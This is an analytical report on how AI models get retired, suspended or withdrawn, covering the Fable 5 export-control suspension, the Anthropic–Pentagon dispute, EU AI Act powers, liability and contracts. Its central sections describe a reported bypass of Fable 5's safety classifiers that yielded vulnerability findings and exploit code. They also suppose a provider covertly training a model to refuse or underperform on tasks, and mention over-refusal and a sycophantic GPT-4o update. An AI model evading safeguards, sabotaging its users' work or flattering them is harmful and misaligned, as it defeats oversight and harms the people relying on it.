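According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, each newer model has a page that gives its earliest retirement date and a notice period of either six months or 45 days. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, including their exceptions for safety or compliance, and has no minimum period on Bedrock.

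AWS made a firmer promise for OpenAI's flagship model. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists 8 September 2027 as the earliest retirement date, with at least six months' notice. If OpenAI found a grave fault in the model before then, it could use its safety exception to withdraw the model from its own API, but on Bedrock the published date would be an obstacle. AWS could probably still act, since its general terms in 2025 had exceptions for security. It also seems unlikely to keep selling a model that its maker had publicly called dangerous. But customers cannot see the agreement between the two companies, so they do not know whether OpenAI can order a shutdown or only request one.

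After the final date, requests to Bedrock fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider, so a customer with enough money may still keep an old version.

Government customers can sometimes use a model for longer too. Microsoft keeps GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027 in its separate cloud for US agencies, a year longer than in its commercial cloud, but it did not extend GPT-4o there. Microsoft operates both clouds and can switch off a model in either.

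### A copy the provider cannot reach

When a model runs inside a customer's isolated network, the provider may have no way to change it. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic had a way to change Claude in military systems.

The dispute began over limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that it had judged Claude not safe or reliable enough for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) had earlier agreed to those limits. When Anthropic kept to them, the President ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hours later, the Secretary of War told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

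The formal letter came on 4 March 2026. Writing for Anthropic in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei argued that the letter's wording covered only customers who used Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Anthropic sued in federal court in San Francisco, in a case named *Anthropic v. US Department of War*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. It also took the matter to a federal appeals court in Washington.

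In a 40-page filing that month, the government argued that Anthropic's access to the department's warfighting infrastructure was an unacceptable risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. The government warned that the company might switch Claude off or change the model's behavior before or during a military operation.

In a passage quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Ramasamy denied on Anthropic's behalf that the company had a back door or remote "kill switch", or that its staff could log into a military system to modify or disable a model. The company said it could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider, which AI News identifies as Amazon Web Services, approved, and that it could not see what military users typed. Another Anthropic executive, Sarah Heck, wrote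 that the company did not want a veto over tactical decisions. Anthropic repeated the main points to the appeals court in April and added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

Both accounts come from parties to a lawsuit. Anthropic's is more specific and fits how isolated networks work. In the passage the Washington Examiner quotes, the government describes something Anthropic might attempt but does not explain how the attempt could succeed during an operation. Anthropic has the stronger argument on that point.

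The government's worry about changes made beforehand is harder to dismiss. Anthropic trains the models, so it could in principle train a new version to refuse certain military tasks, or to do them badly, and offer it as an ordinary update. The right to approve updates protects the government only if its tests would catch such a change. OpenAI's own testers missed a fault in GPT-4o in 2025 even though nobody had tried to hide it. A provider could also build an expiry date into software it installs for a customer. Anthropic denies having any such switch, but a cautious customer would want to inspect the software for one.

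The government can protect itself simply by keeping the version it has already tested. Pinning works almost completely here, unlike on the provider's servers, because nobody outside can replace the weights or alter a filter. But it also makes safety faults harder to fix. If Anthropic discovered that the military's version gave dangerously wrong answers under some conditions, it could warn the department and offer a corrected version, but it could not install one. If the department distrusted the update for the reasons it gave in court, the faulty version would stay in use. The designation makes this more likely because it gives the department a reason to refuse anything new from the company.

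Anthropic might still have rights under its contract, such as the right to object to a forbidden use. To enforce them it would have to learn of the use, and it says it cannot see what military users ask. The lawsuits may not settle whether anyone could alter Claude remotely, because a court can decide whether the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views without resolving that technical dispute.

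### Open weights and the update clause

Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have tried to keep the power to correct them through the licence. The best-known attempt is the OpenRAIL family (Open and Responsible AI Licenses), which allows free use, including commercial use, but forbids a list of harmful uses. BigScience, a research collaboration, wrote one of the first for its language models and described the licence's aim as balancing open and responsible development. Anyone who adapts a licensed model must pass the restrictions on.

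Clause 7 of these early licences allowed the licensor to restrict use of the model, "remotely or otherwise", if the use violated the licence. It also required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* explains that BigScience intended the update requirement for critical failures, so that users would have to move to a corrected version if a model turned out to cause unforeseen harm.

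Some people in the AI community objected that the wording went much further than that. A user could read it as a duty to pay for every update, even if the new version was worse. A later licence, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the duty to update for this reason. Another licence in the same family, for models that write code, keeps the right to restrict use remotely under a heading that still mentions updates, according to the text on ScanCode LicenseDB.

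Removing the duty to update also narrowed the licensor's power to restrict use, because the licensor may restrict only use that violates the licence. While users had to update, a company that knowingly stayed on a dangerous version was arguably in violation, and the licensor had grounds to act. Without that duty, a company can run the dangerous version for a permitted purpose without violating the licence, so the licensor can act against misuse but not against an unsafe model. A duty to update only after the developer announced a critical failure would have answered the objection about cost and kept the original purpose.

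It would still have been hard to enforce. A licensor can do little "remotely" unless it also hosts the model, because a file of weights does not send information back to the developer or receive instructions from it. The developer usually does not know who has downloaded the model. Even if the developer found the insurer running an old version, it would have to show that the insurer had not made "reasonable efforts", and the insurer could reply that it had spent months adapting that version to its claims. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* acknowledges that licence restrictions may not be enough to stop misuse, and relies partly on their deterrent effect.

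In practice, the licensor has more influence over the platforms that host a model than over its users. The RAIL Initiative suggests writing to the user first, then asking the hosting platform to take the file down, and going to court only in exceptional cases. A takedown makes the model harder for new users to find, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

Cloud companies also host open-weight models, and each sets its own retirement dates. Microsoft planned to retire the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model on 13 August 2026, and AWS set a date of 30 March 2027. These dates matter to the many businesses that cannot run such a large model themselves. A business with the hardware can download the weights and keep using the same version, along with any faults that later versions have fixed.

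## Government orders and legal duties to intervene

A government can stop a model even if its provider considers it safe and its customers want to keep it. The US government did so in June 2026, when it used export-control law against Anthropic's newest models with less than a day's warning. The European Union has a slower procedure written specifically for AI models. Under liability law, a provider may later have to pay for harm caused by an update it should not have made or a model it should have withdrawn.

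### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers that passed some requests, including many about cybersecurity, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

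On Thursday 11 June, Amazon called US officials. Its researchers had found a way to word requests that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so its motives puzzled many people. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

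Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

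The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It did not order Anthropic to switch the models off. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The requirement therefore covered an engineer in Paris, a Canadian in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

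Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its other models kept running. The legal-prohibition trigger in its suspension clause plainly covered foreign customers. It covered an American firm with only American staff less directly, because the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve that firm.

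On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms on 1 July, and cloud partners restored it soon afterwards. The suspension lasted 19 days (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). It was the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

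### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In his letter, Lutnick justified the licence requirement by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other officials stressed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence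 (2026) reported a senior official's view that the company's response had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had three main objections:

- the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities;
- other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass;
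- the government had given only verbal evidence and had not followed a transparent statutory process.

Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. But it argued that recalling a model for every narrow bypass of its safeguards would halt new releases across the industry, because no provider can yet make a model that resists them all.

The technical evidence favours Anthropic, although the company produced much of it. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. If these results are correct, Chinese military intelligence could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the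 Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The government's best argument holds even if this bypass was minor. Officials had a report that a very capable model could be tricked, and a narrow trick may lead to a broad one. Pausing the model for a day to check would have done Anthropic and its customers little harm compared with what officials feared. An unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

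That argument supports a pause of a day or two better than one of 19 days. It also does not explain why the order restricted access by nationality, since an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied fully with the letter while keeping Fable 5 open to Americans and leaving the bypass unrepaired. The order protected people in the United States only because Anthropic could not block foreign users alone.

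### How Fable 5 changed on its return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When the system blocks a request, it tells the user and then sends the request to Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly, the case for suspending the model looks weaker.

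Anthropic did not mention new weights, so a customer that requested Fable 5 under the same model name on 12 June and 1 July probably got the same weights both times, with a stricter filter on the later date. A small rise in wrongful blocks matters more for agents than for single questions. If a coding agent makes 50 requests per task and the classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of them at random, about one task in ten would include an answer from Opus 4.8. At 1%, about two in five would.

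Users had other complaints after the return. Some said that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, although the dispute with the government had concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic also planned to let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, a date it later extended to 12 July, and to require paid credits after that. These terms were commercial, but customers encountered them in the same week as the safety change.

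Anthropic relaxed the safeguards on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, customers who use its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that developers' frustration with those interventions had been a major criticism of the company, and that one founder said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. The new safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

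Anthropic also allows users to find software vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. Within three months of the suspension, it was therefore allowing most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get, which suggests that the June classifier was stricter than the danger required. Anthropic still prohibits using the model to write exploits, which were the more worrying part of the report.

### Whether the order was lawful

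Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

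Neither ground fits a hosted model well. A foreign customer sends questions and receives answers, but never gets the software. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which implies that it does not already have that power. The rule on military intelligence concerns named countries, whereas the letter covered the whole world.

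The government could respond that Congress wrote the 2018 Act broadly to cover new technologies, and that a model output containing working attack code is itself technical information leaving the country. That would justify controls on some outputs more easily than on all access to the model.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company with software developers in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June to have the directive set aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short suspension is hard to test in court because it usually ends before a judge can rule.

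Members of Congress also objected to the directive. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they called it a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for other AI companies. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

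An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Kessler also said that, after this episode, companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the scheme. That threat makes the scheme voluntary only in form. A provider that wants to avoid a repeat will probably submit its most capable models early and withdraw them quickly when officials ask, even if it disagrees with them.

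The risk to customers is greatest for the newest models. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as the same kind of threat because they fell short of Mythos. The National Law Review article *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned especially about software that automatically adopts the latest model. A business that had pinned Opus 4.8 was unaffected on 12 June, while one that always moved to the newest release lost access to it after three days.

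### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the express power that the US government lacked. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities and reach could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

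| Rule | Who must act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models, at the Commission's request | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

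The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure from providers "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with its general duties, such as documentation. It can ask for mitigation if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

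The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall differ from ordinary usage. For AI systems, withdrawal means preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from users or disabling it. The definitions do not mention models, but the same distinction would make sense for them. Withdrawing a hosted model might mean closing it to new customers, while recalling it would mean switching it off for existing ones. An order that used only the word "withdraw" could leave a provider unsure whether to cut off existing customers.

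Withdrawal or recall is the most severe of the three measures, but its clause sets no condition beyond necessity and appropriateness, whereas mitigation requires an evaluation and a substantiated concern. A court would probably still expect the Commission to identify a breach or a real risk before using this power. An accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, presents all three measures as ways of enforcing a provider's obligations, and it would be odd to require stronger evidence for mitigation than for withdrawal.

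Providers have more time to respond under the Act than Anthropic had. Before it requests anything, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The Act also applies procedural rights from an EU regulation on product safety checks, under which authorities must normally give a company at least ten working days to be heard. Authorities can act before hearing the company if health, safety or another public interest requires urgent action.

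A bypass like the one Amazon reported could count as urgent on the day of the report. But the Commission would still have had to state its grounds, and it could have limited its request to the weakness in the classifier. Its power covers only the EU market. A provider can apply that limit more easily than a rule about nationality, because billing addresses and network locations roughly show where a customer is but not the nationality of its staff. The provider could therefore withdraw a model in Europe and keep it available elsewhere.

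Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to act even when nobody has made a request. They must assess and mitigate such risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. These duties have applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for a first report, including two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and fifteen days after other serious harm.

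Article 55 does not require the provider to tell customers about an incident, so the AI Office might learn of a dangerous fault and the planned correction weeks before the insurer sees its refusal rate rise.

### Products built on a hosted model

Article 20 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses. The company that puts such a system on the market has the legal duty to correct it. This company is often a customer of the model's provider, but the Act calls it a "provider" too.

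Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants using a hosted model. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so if the firm has reason to think the tool breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the businesses that use the tool. If the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

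If a new snapshot ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the firm has a legal duty to correct the fault even though somebody else introduced it. It cannot repair the model's weights, but it can rewrite its prompt, return to an older snapshot that is still available, change to another model or switch the tool off. Pinning helps the firm comply because the firm can go back to a version that passed its tests. But if the provider has retired that version, or if the fault comes from a classifier that the firm cannot avoid, switching the tool off may be the only lawful choice.

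These rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Article 20 now starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 20*). The insurer's claims assistant is probably not a high-risk system, because the Act's insurance category concerns assessing people's risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

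### Liability for harmful and missing updates

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

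Under product liability law, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence would have made sense for a toaster, which the factory cannot change after it leaves the shop. The directive takes the defence away if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, including:

- a software update or upgrade;
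- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

The manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. A provider of a hosted model nearly always can.

If a provider released an update like the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 in a product covered by the directive, and a user suffered medically recognised psychological harm because the model encouraged a delusion, the provider could not avoid liability by proving that the original version was sound. The user would still have to prove a defect and a causal link, although the directive eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. The provider might argue that the model's words caused the harm and that information is not a product under the directive. The user would reply that the claim concerns software that behaves dangerously. Courts have not yet settled the question.

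The rule on missing updates is harder to apply to pinned snapshots. If an old snapshot gives unsafe medical advice, its successor doesn't, and a health app stays on the old one, the provider can argue that it offered the new snapshot and the app's maker declined it. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, and a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A manufacturer is also not liable when the owner fails to install a safety update the manufacturer supplied.

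That defence is much stronger if the provider told customers that the new snapshot corrected a danger. A notice advertising the successor as faster and cheaper hardly looks like the supply of a safety update. The app's maker is also a manufacturer, so the provider's silence does not free it from liability to the patient, who can claim the whole loss from either company. Neither company can exclude this liability in its terms of service.

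The directive does little for business customers because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. They can claim for death, injury, psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. An insurer that overpays policyholders because an updated model misread their claims cannot recover the money under the directive.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, shortly before the directive began to cover new products, so OpenAI could argue that the older rules govern it permanently. But a later update that substantially changes a product can make it count as a new one, and a person who first got access in 2027 might argue that the service reached them only then, just as each car leaves the factory separately. If courts accepted OpenAI's argument, providers would have a perverse incentive to keep old snapshots unchanged.

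### US suits over models left in service

In the United States, families have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, faulting the company for failing to intervene as well as for the original design. In the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a San Francisco court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged him over months of conversation. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

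The Raines claim defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They also asked the court to order changes to the product, including automatically ending conversations about self-harm methods. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they alleged that OpenAI had loosened its instructions to the model about self-harm before Adam's death. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

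Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over deaths. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic. The April 2025 rollback matters more to these cases than to the Raines' suit. Adam died two weeks before the faulty update, so OpenAI's response to it can't show what the company knew while he was alive. The deaths in the later suits came in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the danger of a model that flatters its users.

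Whether AI software counts as a product under US liability law is disputed. In a case against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

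California law already allows a negligence claim for failing to recall a product. The injured person must show that the manufacturer learned of the danger after the sale and that a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or repaired the product. A carmaker can cite the cost of finding and fixing every vehicle. An AI provider can withdraw a hosted model in hours, so it will struggle to argue that a recall was impractical. It can still cite the people and businesses that rely on the model safely, and a jury would have to weigh their interests against the danger to a smaller number of people.

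OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in August 2025 might receive particular attention under that test. Leaving an old model running can be mere inaction, but restoring one is a new decision, made with everything the provider has learned since launch. Plaintiffs could ask what OpenAI checked before giving in to users' requests.

Fear of lawsuits can also make a provider slower to act, because a correction may be used as evidence that the old version was defective. California generally bars such evidence in negligence cases, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the bar does not apply to strict product liability. Under the EU directive, a court may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, although the recall alone creates no presumption. A provider that expects to be sued anyway is still better off correcting the model early, since it would otherwise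 have to explain to a jury why it left the model running after learning of a fault.

### The legal force of published safety policies

Large providers publish policies promising to restrict their models if certain dangers appear. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if it could not adequately control the risk from a deployed model, it would replace the model with a less capable one until the required safeguards were ready. In June 2026, after the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic proposed to score bypasses by severity and to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the worst ones as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

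A customer will seldom be able to enforce a provider's promise to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic's commercial terms do not list its scaling policy among the documents that form the contract, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy, as it has done several times since 2023. An insurer that wanted a dangerous model withdrawn would therefore have little basis to sue. The policy would not help an insurer that wanted to keep the model either, because it promises removal.

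Under consumer protection law, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive claims, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. A provider could face a similar charge if it publicly promised to withdraw a model at a given level of danger, knew the model had reached that level and did nothing. Vague wording protects the provider, because a promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to break.

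California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law largely lets developers choose their own safeguards, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks. A promise about sycophancy therefore falls outside the definition.

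Whether a promise is legally binding depends on which document contains it. Anthropic assessed Fable 5.1 against both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet the California law. A promise in the framework binds the company until it publishes a change. The same promise in the scaling policy is mostly a matter of reputation, unless a regulator can show that the promise misled the public. Having two documents lets providers make more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, but it also lets them keep their most demanding promises where the attorney general can't enforce them.

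European law also gives force to published commitments. Providers that signed the EU's code of practice can rely on it to demonstrate that they meet their duties under Article 55, and the code requires them to write a safety framework and follow it. A signatory that ignored its own threshold for restricting a model would lose that benefit and give the Commission evidence of a breach. If a provider made a commitment during a structured dialogue and the Commission made that commitment binding by decision, the provider could no longer withdraw it on its own.

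## When a customer can challenge a change or recover losses

Regulators can fine a provider, and people whom a model has harmed can sue it. A business that has only lost a model it relied on usually has to base its claim on its contract. Standard contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator and exclude liability for most of the losses such a business suffers. Some legal doctrines limit the provider's freedom, but they help customers less than one might expect.

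### Where a dispute goes

Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer with a complaint must first fill in a form and try to settle the matter informally. If that fails after 60 days, either side can start arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. The side that starts it pays the filing fees. Anthropic allows 45 days for informal talks before arbitration. Both companies bar class actions, so customers who lose the same model must each bring their own claim. OpenAI's arbitration provider may group similar claims, but only if 25 or more customers file through the same or similar lawyers within 90 days.

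Irish law governs both companies' contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, while California law governs their contracts with customers elsewhere. A British business that bought from OpenAI under the 2025 text had a contract with the American company, governed by Irish law, and any in-person hearing would take place in San Francisco unless both sides agreed on another location.

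The waiting periods hurt a customer that wants its model back most, because it needs an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, within days. OpenAI's agreement lets either side go straight to court for an injunction only to stop abuse of the services or infringement of intellectual property, and OpenAI is much more likely than its customers to have such complaints. An insurer that wants a withdrawn snapshot restored would have to ask the arbitrator. Anthropic's agreement lets both sides seek equitable relief, which includes injunctions, so its customers can probably ask a court.

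### What the caps leave

To recover losses, a customer must first show that the provider broke a promise. OpenAI's customers can point to its warranty that the services match their documentation. Anthropic makes no such promise, offers its services "as available" and disclaims any warranty of uninterrupted use, so its customers may struggle to find a breach.

Suppose a provider wrongly cuts off an insurer for two weeks, and the insurer loses $505,000 and can prove a breach. The insurer pays $20,000 a month, so a liability limit of twelve months' fees comes to $240,000.

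| Loss | Amount | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, general limits | Anthropic, Service Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime for adjusters who read claims by hand | $90,000 | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Extra cost of a substitute model | $15,000 | Arguable | No | No |
| Profit on policies that it fails to sell | $400,000 | No | No | No |
| Most that it could recover | | $105,000 | $90,000 | Nothing |

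The cap makes no difference here because the exclusions remove most of the loss. Anthropic, like OpenAI, excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. It also excludes the cost of buying substitute services, and might argue that the adjusters' overtime is such a cost. The last column applies to a stoppage that Anthropic's suspension clause permits.

The cap matters more to small customers. A firm that pays $500 a month can recover at most $6,000, however large its direct losses.

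Anthropic's terms lack OpenAI's exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but California law supplies part of one. The state's Civil Code forbids contracts that excuse a party from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also stops a party from limiting damages for wilful injury. The court added that companies may still limit liability for a breach of contract, even a deliberate one, if the breach violates no separate legal duty. A provider that knowingly retires a model early to save money could therefore keep its liability cap, but it may lose the cap if it lies about the reason, because fraud violates a separate duty.

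### When a government orders the change

OpenAI's agreement also has a force majeure clause, which excuses failures caused by conditions beyond a party's reasonable control. The May 2025 text lists "governmental action" as an example. If the US government had sent OpenAI an order like the one that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, OpenAI could have relied on this clause as well as its right to suspend when the law requires it.

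The clause covers only failures that result from the outside event. American firms lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not check nationality, and an OpenAI customer in the same position could argue that such checks were within OpenAI's control. OpenAI would reply that no company could build a reliable check in an afternoon. That argument is probably enough for the first days of an outage but less convincing after several months.

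The clause gives customers no matching relief because it does not excuse payment. ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026) quotes the same exception from the version dated 1 January 2026. A customer that pays only for what it uses would owe nothing for a model it cannot call. A customer with a minimum commitment would still owe that minimum, although it could spend it on OpenAI's other models.

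### The price of leaving OpenAI after an update

A customer's right to leave after an update materially reduces the services is of little use if leaving costs as much as staying, and the May 2025 text is unclear about whether it does.

Suppose a customer has committed to spend $1.2 million over a year, in monthly payments of $100,000. After five months, it has paid $500,000, with $700,000 remaining. OpenAI then emails it about an update that removes a function its product needs. The customer has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give thirty days' notice if it does. Under a general clause, notice emailed to the account address counts as given when OpenAI sends it, so the customer should count the five days from then.

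Under Section 11.3, any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due immediately when the agreement ends, "except for a termination by Customer for cause". The agreement, however, does not define "for cause".

| Choice | Paid after the update | Further service |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $700,000 over seven months | Seven months |
| Leave, if an exit after an update is not "for cause" | $700,000 within about a month | One month |
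| Leave, if it is "for cause" | $100,000 | One month |

OpenAI would argue that lawyers normally use "for cause" to mean ending a contract over the other side's breach. Updating the services is not a breach, since the agreement allows it. On this reading, the customer pays the same amount as if it had stayed, but sooner and for six months' less service, so no sensible customer with a large commitment would leave.

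The customer could use that result as its main argument. Courts prefer a reading that gives every clause some effect, and a right to leave has hardly any if the customer still owes the full minimum commitment. The section on fees also makes that commitment non-cancellable except as "specifically permitted in the Agreement", and the customer can argue that the exit right is such a permission. OpenAI can reply that the right still helps customers without a minimum commitment, so its reading also gives the clause some effect.

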